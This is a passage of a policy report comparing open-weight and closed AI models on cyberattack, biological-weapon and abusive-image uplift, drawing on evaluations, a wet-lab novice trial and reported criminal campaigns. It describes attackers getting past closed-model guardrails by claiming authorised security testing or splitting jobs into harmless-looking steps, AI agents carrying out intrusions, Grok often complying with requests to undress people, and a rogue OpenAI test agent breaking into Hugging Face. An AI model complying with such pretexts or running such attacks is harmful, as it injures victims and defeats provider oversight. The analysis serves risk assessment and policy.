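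Published estimates of the lag in cyber ability range from about four months to more than seven. This range is narrower than the one for general ability, but the estimates for GLM-5.3 still differ.

| Evaluator | Open model | Basis of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
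| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Assessment of September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of its index | 6 to 7 months |

For both models AISI tested, the lag was longer on the simulated network than on short tasks. Any single figure for the cyber lag therefore depends on how many long tasks it includes. AISI's "4 to 7 months" is best read as four or five months for separate skills and about seven for combining them.

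The two estimates of GLM-5.3's lag may put it on opposite sides of the April jump in closed models' ability. According to The Straits Times, CAISI estimated in September that the model was about four months behind leading American systems. Four months before the model's announcement was mid-April, the month of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber ability in October, judged that closed models had reached its level six to seven months earlier. If Epoch counted back from August, that means January or February, before the jump.

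Both could be partly right. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on V8 exploits, which supports CAISI's figure, but it completed only three of Irregular's long scenarios and trailed Mythos Preview on ExploitGym. An average over many skills could easily place such a model between the closed models of February and those of April. When closed models improve in a jump, a modest difference in the mix of tests can change whether an open model ranks with the closed models from before the jump or those from after it.

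The estimates also show why a general index is a poor guide to attack skills. In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber skills developed faster than it expected as it expanded the model's later training. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe that training as giving a general-purpose coding model longer and more varied tasks, rather than building a special security system.

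For the same reason, Kimi K3.1 Pro's high general scores do not show that it is the strongest open model for attacks. Moonshot reduced its cyber capabilities before releasing it, so Kimi K3's results in July do not show how well K3.1 Pro can attack a network either.

### Which abilities still limit users

Open models no longer hold their users back much in finding familiar kinds of software flaw. A user who switched to an unrestricted closed model would gain little on tests such as CyberGym, so controls on closed models make little difference to what people can do in this task. The main exception may be unfamiliar flaws in large programs, where models can recall less from training and have to work for much longer.

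The answer is less settled for exploits. In early August 2026, open models probably could not build a complete browser exploit. By September, users could download GLM-5.3, which sometimes built one when given enough attempts. Its release weakened the effect of Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, because people without access to that model could now do some of the same things. It did not similarly weaken controls on newer closed models, which remain well ahead on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

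Ability limits an unattended open model most clearly in long attacks. Kimi K3's one complete run shows that it has the necessary skills, at least against an undefended network, but it could not use them reliably. Repeated runs can make up for that in a simulation, but less easily in a live, monitored network.

This limit affects beginners more than experts. An expert can notice when a model has gone wrong, correct the plan and give it the next step as a separate short task, which is the kind of work open models do best. A beginner has to rely on the model for planning as well. The tests mostly measure models working alone, so they probably reflect a beginner's situation better than an expert's, and may considerably understate what a skilled attacker can already do with GLM-5.3.

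## Does the claim hold for biological weapons and abusive images?

The limits of models are a much greater obstacle to making biological weapons than to making abusive images. Making a biological weapon requires knowledge, laboratory skill and materials, and a model can supply only some of these. Open models have been good enough to make abusive images since 2022, and a user needs little more than a computer to run one.

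### What models know about biology

A model can help in biology by answering questions, planning a series of experiments, or guiding someone through laboratory work. Evaluators have tested written answers most and laboratory work least, because laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

Two studies from early 2024 tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research institute RAND, had some people write attack plans with a language model's help and others with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but chance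 could explain either difference.

Models soon did much better on written tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. It scored between 52% and 65% on four written tests, beating every human expert except one, who had answered only two questions on one of the tests.

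There is less evidence on open models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several and found their abilities "quite comparable to those of frontier models". The Next Web reports that SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and cyberattacks.

CAISI, the US testing centre, scored GLM-5.2's answers to sensitive biological questions on whether it complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right. CAISI's general science tests give a rough idea of GLM-5.2's knowledge. On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On a harder set of science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and three closed models scored between 79% and 83%.

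If these comparisons also hold for dangerous subjects, a user who wants only biological facts loses little by choosing an open model, and the controls on closed models keep little knowledge from anyone.

Novices can also use models to do computer-based biology. Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of such tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not using the models' full capability.

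Models can help experts too. In tests that Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether such help carries over to laboratory work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured how much the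 models could help a beginner without the usual controls.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks central to making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. The researchers used a harmless virus.

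| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but only by one person, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. AI helped most clearly with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Even there, the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them.

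### What a null result of this size can show

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a useful improvement. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to 17.4%, the chance would have been 73%.

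The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed as the other group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

Experts and forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to complete the core tasks. Only 5.2% of the AI group did, so the forecasts clearly underestimated how hard the work was for beginners. But the forecasts also implied that AI users would succeed 2.25 times as often as the others, and that ratio lies inside the trial's interval. The results therefore don't establish whether the forecasts overestimated AI's proportional benefit.

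After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks for a more precise estimate. They estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a fivefold one is very unlikely for models of that period.

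The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Someone starting from nothing would face more obstacles, though a determined person might also practise for longer than eight weeks and become better at using AI. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a METR post that it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

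The trial also did not test experts, who may matter more because they need less help. There seems to be no published trial of how much AI helps experienced people with this kind of laboratory work, and METR warns that one would be much harder to run. SecureBio's experts, who spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5, thought its refusal to give practical details probably limited its value to beginners. They were more concerned that it could help experienced people plan.

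### Why good test scores did not become laboratory success

Part of the explanation is that the models were often wrong. They gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but frequently recommended the wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Beginners had little way of noticing the models' errors, though an expert might have.

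*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., November 2026) presents a new analysis of participants' conversations with the models. It also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical know-how was not the only thing that held participants back.

Some skills are also hard to learn from written advice. People need to handle cells carefully to avoid contaminating them, and need to know what healthy cells look like to judge whether theirs are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

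Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although doing so might have helped them work out what had gone wrong. But using the models more does not seem to have helped, since people who used them more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### Why better models might narrow the gap

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial, including on which DNA pieces to choose and how to join them. If bad advice caused many of the failures, a repeat of the trial with current models might show a larger benefit, but nobody has published one.

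Lack of practice may also be a weaker barrier than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. Its researchers had expected cell growing to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to do it. But the success rate for the full sequence was much lower, which shows that learning one skill is not enough to carry out the whole process.

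Better software could also reduce the skill people need. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that coding agents make specialised biological AI models easier for beginners to use and let experts test many more designs. Agents might also help someone retrain a specialised model on data its developer deliberately left out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that physical work will become less of a barrier if automated laboratories mature, and cites experiments that AI systems have already run as early signs of this. The review also warns against treating a system's ability as proof that anyone intends to misuse it or could do so in practice.

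Open models can probably now give about as much help as the trial measured with closed models. By spring 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 had overtaken GPT-5, a closed model that participants received late in the trial, on Epoch AI's general index, though a general index is only weak evidence of ability in biology. The trial does not show whether later open models are safe.

This timing is a particular problem for open models. METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release, but notes that this approach does not work for releases that cannot be reversed. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models appeared while participants were in the laboratory. A developer that waits for such evidence before publishing weights will usually wait longer than its competitors.

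### Limits outside the model

Getting information from a model is one small step towards a biological attack, as Guerra points out. The attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

Manufacturers of synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. This screening restricts attackers regardless of which model they used, so it still works after a developer publishes a model's weights. In June 2026 scientists and AI executives signed an open letter calling for stricter controls on synthetic DNA. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering it, and biosecurity experts gave them tempered praise, according to Homeland Security News Wire. RAND recommends combining screening with limits on access to information, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace the attacker.

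These obstacles weaken the link between a model's helpfulness and harm. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift for novices in a future AI trial would be associated with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That would still be very serious, given how many people an outbreak could kill.

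Controls on closed models also let the provider see suspicious requests, a benefit that comparisons of the models' knowledge don't measure. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who might have been trying to weaponise pathogens. The Greek news site enikos.gr, summarising an analysis in The New York Times, says that some requests apparently came from state laboratories abroad. If these people had been running an open model themselves, they might have received similar answers, but the authorities would have missed this warning.

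Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that chatbots such as Claude have so far had a fairly limited effect on biological risk. He thinks this could change as developers build models for biological research. The evidence on beginners using general-purpose models fits his view. Model quality limits these users, but so do their own skill and access to materials, and a better open model would ease only some of these limits.

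### Abusive images

An image model produces the harmful image itself, so the user needs little skill and no laboratory or rare materials. Once a public model can make a convincing picture, very little else prevents people from making abusive ones. Kapoor and colleagues noted that by early 2024 people were already adapting open models to depict particular individuals.

In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it taken down, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under UK law. The IWF warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make as many images as they wanted offline, without any chance of detection.

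*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) attributes most AI-generated sexual imagery of people who had not consented to a small number of image models. The models' developers had trained them on web data that included pornography, published the weights and added too few safeguards. The paper finds the same pattern in video, where by 2025 a few open models had become the main tools for making realistic abusive clips.

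Until recently, the ability of public models limited the production of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse. The IWF found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, as public video models became good enough to make them. Changes in where analysts looked may explain part of the increase. Image models had reached that point about three years earlier. Better image models may still make abuse faster and more convincing, but abusers no longer need them to produce this material.

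A developer can try to reverse this by leaving sexual content out of a new model's training data. Stability AI did so with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Many users disliked the result and stayed with the earlier version, which they already had.

Hosting companies have more influence than that history suggests, because many users look for a model that someone else has already adapted. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models for making images of particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. Civitai, which hosted most of them, banned models of real people that May under pressure from payment companies. The ban made such models harder to find.

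Controls on closed services matter even for abusive images, the area where open models have been capable for longest. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Anyone with some patience could already have made such images with an open model, but Grok required no installation and worked inside a social network where the victims' photographs already were. Weak controls on a closed model therefore greatly increased the abuse.

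Nobody knows what share of abusive images comes from open models. Bengio and colleagues describe the harm from non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but say there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe it is. Images made in private and never shared may leave no record.

Laws can target the sharing of abusive images or the tools used to make them. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These measures help only after someone has shared an image. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to criminalise the possession of AI tools designed to make images of child sexual abuse. Police who find an adapted model on a suspect's computer could then bring a case without first finding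 an image it made.

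## Which models do attackers and defenders choose?

Attackers can use open or closed models, so their choices are evidence of what limits them. Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI in September 2026. This seems odd, because attackers could escape the providers' controls by running an open model privately.

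Attackers may put up with the controls because open models are much less useful to them. Or the controls may cost them so little that they have no reason to switch. Suppose a closed model succeeds at a task with probability C and an open one with probability O, and the closed model's controls let through a share s of attempts. An attacker who cares only about success chooses the closed model when

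C × s > O, or s > O / C.

In the invented example from the start, this threshold was 25%. It would have been 90% if the open model had succeeded 36% of the time instead of 10%. So unless open models are nearly as good as closed ones, a preference for closed models doesn't suggest that the controls are nearly useless.

If attackers choose closed models for their ability, they should favour the newest ones, work hard to get past the controls, and move to open models as these improve. If the controls hardly hinder them, simple tricks should be enough to get past them, and attackers might keep using closed models that open ones have already matched. The best evidence would come from following a group after a provider bans it, to see which model it uses next and whether its attacks become less successful.

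### What providers can see

Many of the best-known cases come from Anthropic's reports about its own models. In August 2025 Anthropic said a hacker had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 companies (Semafor, *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt*, 2025). The next month Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Knutsson reports in *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine* that Claude did 80–90% of the work, though only a few break-ins succeeded. The attackers had split the job into harmless-looking steps and told Claude it was doing authorised security testing.

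RUSI cites three later reports. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals were preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale, and said it was highly confident that they had developed the exploit with AI. In June Anthropic reported growing use of models to write malware and steal passwords and data. In July OpenAI said it had disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. The Anthropic and OpenAI reports cover closed models, but Google's finding that criminals used AI does not show whether the model was open or closed.

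A provider can describe misuse in detail only if it happens on the provider's own service. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that hackers whose methods resembled those of the Russian group Midnight Blizzard had used AI at nearly every stage of attacks on Ukrainian targets. They had built a system that rewrote their malware whenever security software detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, no AI company would have had a record of their requests.

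This bias could account for most of the difference in the documented cases. Suppose attackers run 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with privately run open ones. Investigators find 5% of each through victims or attackers' mistakes, and providers independently detect 30% of the campaigns on their services. The expected numbers of documented campaigns are then

- closed models: 100 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) = 33.5
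- open models: 100 × 0.05 = 5.

Closed models would account for 87% of the documented cases even if attackers used open and closed models equally. They would still account for half if attackers ran nearly seven times as many campaigns with open models as with closed ones. All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.

Using an open model does not always keep an attacker's requests private. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware used by the Russian group APT28. LameHug sent written instructions to Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder through Hugging Face's service and ran the commands the model returned. Hugging Face could in principle have monitored those requests, as Anthropic does with Claude. A researcher at MITRE, an American research organisation, called the operation "fairly primitive", according to Infosecurity Magazine's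 *MITRE* (2025).

### What attackers' own servers show

Attackers sometimes leave their servers open to the internet, which lets investigators see whichever model they used. This gives a fairer comparison than providers' reports, though it still over-represents careless attackers.

The security company CrowdStrike examined four groups that had left their AI systems exposed in this way between May and August 2026. The groups used both Claude and DeepSeek models, almost always older versions, according to NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike*. Claude Code was central to all four campaigns described in kv.by's Russian-language article *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*. One attacker used two Claude Code agents against at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, one to choose each step from a prepared plan and the other to carry it out.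 An Indonesian attacker with limited technical skills sometimes had to push the model to keep trying, but still broke into several government domains.

One Chinese hacker had different preferences, mainly using DeepSeek and barely testing Western tools. Palo Alto Networks' research team found the hacker after the hacker's AI agent misconfigured a file server. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), the agent found targets and downloaded exploits without help, but none of its attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three.

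In November the FBI published findings on ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents to carry out break-ins. Attackers connect it to a model of their choice. Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI attributed this to the models' mix of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible guardrails when attackers presented the work as security testing.

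The FBI's findings are newer than RUSI's and suggest the opposite, but they don't show that attackers in general have moved to open models. They cover only users of one program, ARTEX, and several of the known ARTEX campaigns were run by Chinese-speaking attackers, who may already have preferred DeepSeek. Some attackers also combine tools. One used ARTEX with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

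### The DeepSeek attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike reported that a group it links to China and calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX and DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. All the activity took place over 11 days and came from one ARTEX controller, the server that directs the agents.

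The agents tried several ways into a target at once and changed their approach when one failed, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that a human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese, such as to extract administrators' passwords or find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. In the same article, Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said a person working by hand typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

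CrowdStrike's threat hunters noticed the attacks, and the controller intermittently exposed the group's tools, target files and records of the agents' actions. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company recovered some of these records. If the controller had not been exposed, CrowdStrike might have seen the break-ins without learning which model the attackers were using.

The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, but it told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and no government or victim had confirmed its findings when they appeared.

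CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) also does not establish that the group ran DeepSeek privately. It refers to "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM", and ARTEX can connect to models through their providers' services. If the group used a hosted copy, it benefited from the host's weak deployment controls, though it could have turned to the open weights if the host had blocked it.

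### How much the controls cost attackers

Closed models' controls often seem to hinder attackers only slightly. The security company Cisco Talos collected logs that AI tools had left on computers and found that attackers usually needed only to claim they had permission. Some said they owned the target, while others split the work across several sessions. But Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws heavily on logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it too may under-represent privately run open models.

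Attackers can also get around account bans. One of the four groups CrowdStrike described reached Claude through a Chinese proxy service. Amazon found a campaign in which attackers stole access keys for AI services, then used them to pay for AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

The preference for older versions also suggests that many attackers do not need the most capable models. Open models had already matched some older closed ones on short security tasks, though an attacker might still prefer Claude for longer work or because Claude Code is convenient. Meyers said the four groups used AI to exploit common security weaknesses quickly and on a large scale, and had not relied on new hacking techniques or unknown flaws.

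Controls do affect some attackers' choices. Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, says Chinese hackers want Western models but have to work much harder to get past those models' guardrails. He calls DeepSeek their "AI of choice" in The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*. Cisco Talos saw one attacker give up on a model that refused and complete the task with an uncensored one. Another had to keep arguing with a model to get it to improve a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but the model had already written a working version.

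When attackers can switch to DeepSeek and still break in, controls on Claude change which model they use but don't greatly limit what they can do. This seems true of many routine attacks on known flaws. As of August 2026, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger open model. TeamT5 thinks the model's price deters hackers, which suggests that a weaker model is often enough for them.

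These cases provide much less evidence about attacks that only the best closed models can carry out, because if controls prevent such attacks, there may be no incident for investigators to find. The simulated attacks suggest that controls could matter more in such cases, because open models are still much less reliable at long operations. After a provider bans a group, it also can no longer see what the group does, so public reports rarely show whether the ban made the group less successful.

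### When controls block defenders

Closed models' controls also affect defenders. To analyse the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, which closed models refused to process. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

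Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to process more than 17,000 records left by the intruding agents, according to Exame's Portuguese-language article *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had weakened the agents' refusals for a test. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said GLM-5.2 helped the company contain the attack very quickly. In Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, he adds that the closed models were slower and more expensive.

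The controls kept Hugging Face from using stronger models and slowed its investigation. It could still investigate because a good enough open model was available. Z.ai had released that model, GLM-5.2, only a month earlier. Before that release, Hugging Face would have had to use a weaker open model or do more of the work by hand.

Guardrails stopped a real investigator, even though many attackers got past them by claiming to be security testers. One likely reason is that attackers can break a job into innocent-looking requests, whereas an investigator has to show the model the malicious code itself. A filter that checks only the content of requests may therefore be stricter with the investigator.

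Another security company, Tenzai, won a three-month HackerOne contest in 2026 with Z.ai's open-weight models. Competitors looked for vulnerabilities in the live networks of governments, banks, airlines and other organisations (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*). Tenzai's win shows that open models can be very useful to skilled defenders on real systems. It is weaker evidence that controls on closed models held defenders back, since Tenzai may have preferred open models so it could adapt them or run them more cheaply.

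### Vetted access for defenders

Providers can reduce the harm to defenders by verifying their identities and placing fewer restrictions on those they approve. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work. According to CNA, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued after the Hugging Face incident that companies should control access to particular abilities instead of refusing everyone.

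OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. By then Hugging Face had analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 and published its account. A defender that applies for trusted access only after noticing an attack may get it too late. The FBI says some ARTEX attackers have gone from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

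Organisations can avoid this delay by applying in advance, just as Hugging Face advises them to have a tested model ready on their own servers. But a small hospital without security staff may never apply. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue wants powerful models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, objects that restricting legitimate defenders puts them at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

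Even an approved defender using a closed model has to send evidence from the attack to another company, which may be unacceptable if the evidence contains passwords or patients' records. Approved accounts would also attract the thieves Amazon observed, since a stolen key could give them access to abilities that ordinary customers do not have.

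## How much do hardware and later training change what users can do?

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because it had servers large enough to run the model. Many people who download the same weights cannot run it, or can run only a slow or compressed copy. Results also depend on how long users run the model on a task, what software they connect it to, and whether anyone has trained it further. The model's ability therefore differs from user to user and can keep rising after release.

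### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its parameters in fast memory. Users can save space by rounding the parameters, a step called quantisation. Developers often store parameters at 16 bits each. Rounding them to 4 bits cuts the memory to a quarter and usually costs some accuracy. There are eight bits in a byte, so

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

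Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, according to its developer, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the same figure.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Cards of 80 GB needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 5 |
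| A 27-billion model | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or one good gaming card |

These are minimums, because the computer also needs working memory for the text the model is handling, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Eighteen cards hold 1,440 GB, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would leave only 40 GB free. Kimi K3 is the same size, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 data-centre chips for serving it to many users, according to the card-rental company Thunder Compute.

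Large models need less computing power than their size suggests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* explains that the K3 model includes 896 "experts", or groups of parameters, but uses only 16 of them for each token. All 896 must be in memory because the next token may need different ones. A machine with plenty of memory and modest computing power can therefore run such a model slowly. Alpha Insights reports that in January 2026 the developer Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on two Mac Studio desktop computers at 24 tokens a second.

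That is fast enough for a conversation, but it is only about two million tokens a day. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in its simulated network attacks. Generating that many would take 48 days on Cheema's machines. Much of the total is probably text that the model reads, which is faster than generating it, but a long attack run on these machines would still be slow.

### Renting the hardware

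Few users have to buy the 18 data-centre cards needed for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because they can rent them. Suppose a card costs $30,000 to buy and $3 an hour to rent. Buying all 18 would cost $540,000, but renting them would cost $54 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. Renting the five cards needed for GLM-5.2 would cost $15 an hour. These prices would stop many hobbyists from running the largest models for long, but not a criminal group that expects to extort far more from its victims.

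Cloud companies generally ask for an account and a means of payment, and may review a new customer's request for many powerful cards. These checks mostly protect the companies against fraud and unpaid bills. Their terms usually forbid hacking, but they don't normally inspect which models customers run on rented machines, and they may learn of an attack only when a victim complains. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The reporting rule would not have applied to someone who rented five cards to run a finished model.

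Users can also pay a host that already runs the model. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the $54 that rents the cards for an hour would buy 5.4 million output tokens. Hosted use is common. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, were open-weight.

Users who pay a host to run a model are again subject to any deployment controls the host applies. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in his essay *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai checks requests on its own service with a classifier and monitors the model's reasoning. People who want both privacy and a very large model have to buy or rent machines.

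Cost matters to lawful users too. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use. The most common answer, given by 27%, was the cost of computing or other infrastructure, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Cost may limit criminals less, especially if they use stolen cards or access keys.

### What one gaming card can run

A small model avoids most of these costs. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming card, then priced at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is still its newest estimate for consumer hardware. One example in its data, a 31-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025, scored 53 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. OpenAI's o3-mini had passed that score six months earlier. By August, the leading closed model,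 GPT-5, scored 69.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The estimate also predates most of the progress in agents, and a small model that answers exam questions well can still lose track of a task that takes hours.

In Mozilla's figures for September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one card scored 23 points below. That card may be a data-centre card, which has more memory than a gaming card. Points don't convert neatly into months, but a 23-point gap, compared with nine for GLM-5.2 in June, probably means a much longer lag than most published estimates, which cover the largest open models.

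### What a longer run costs and gains

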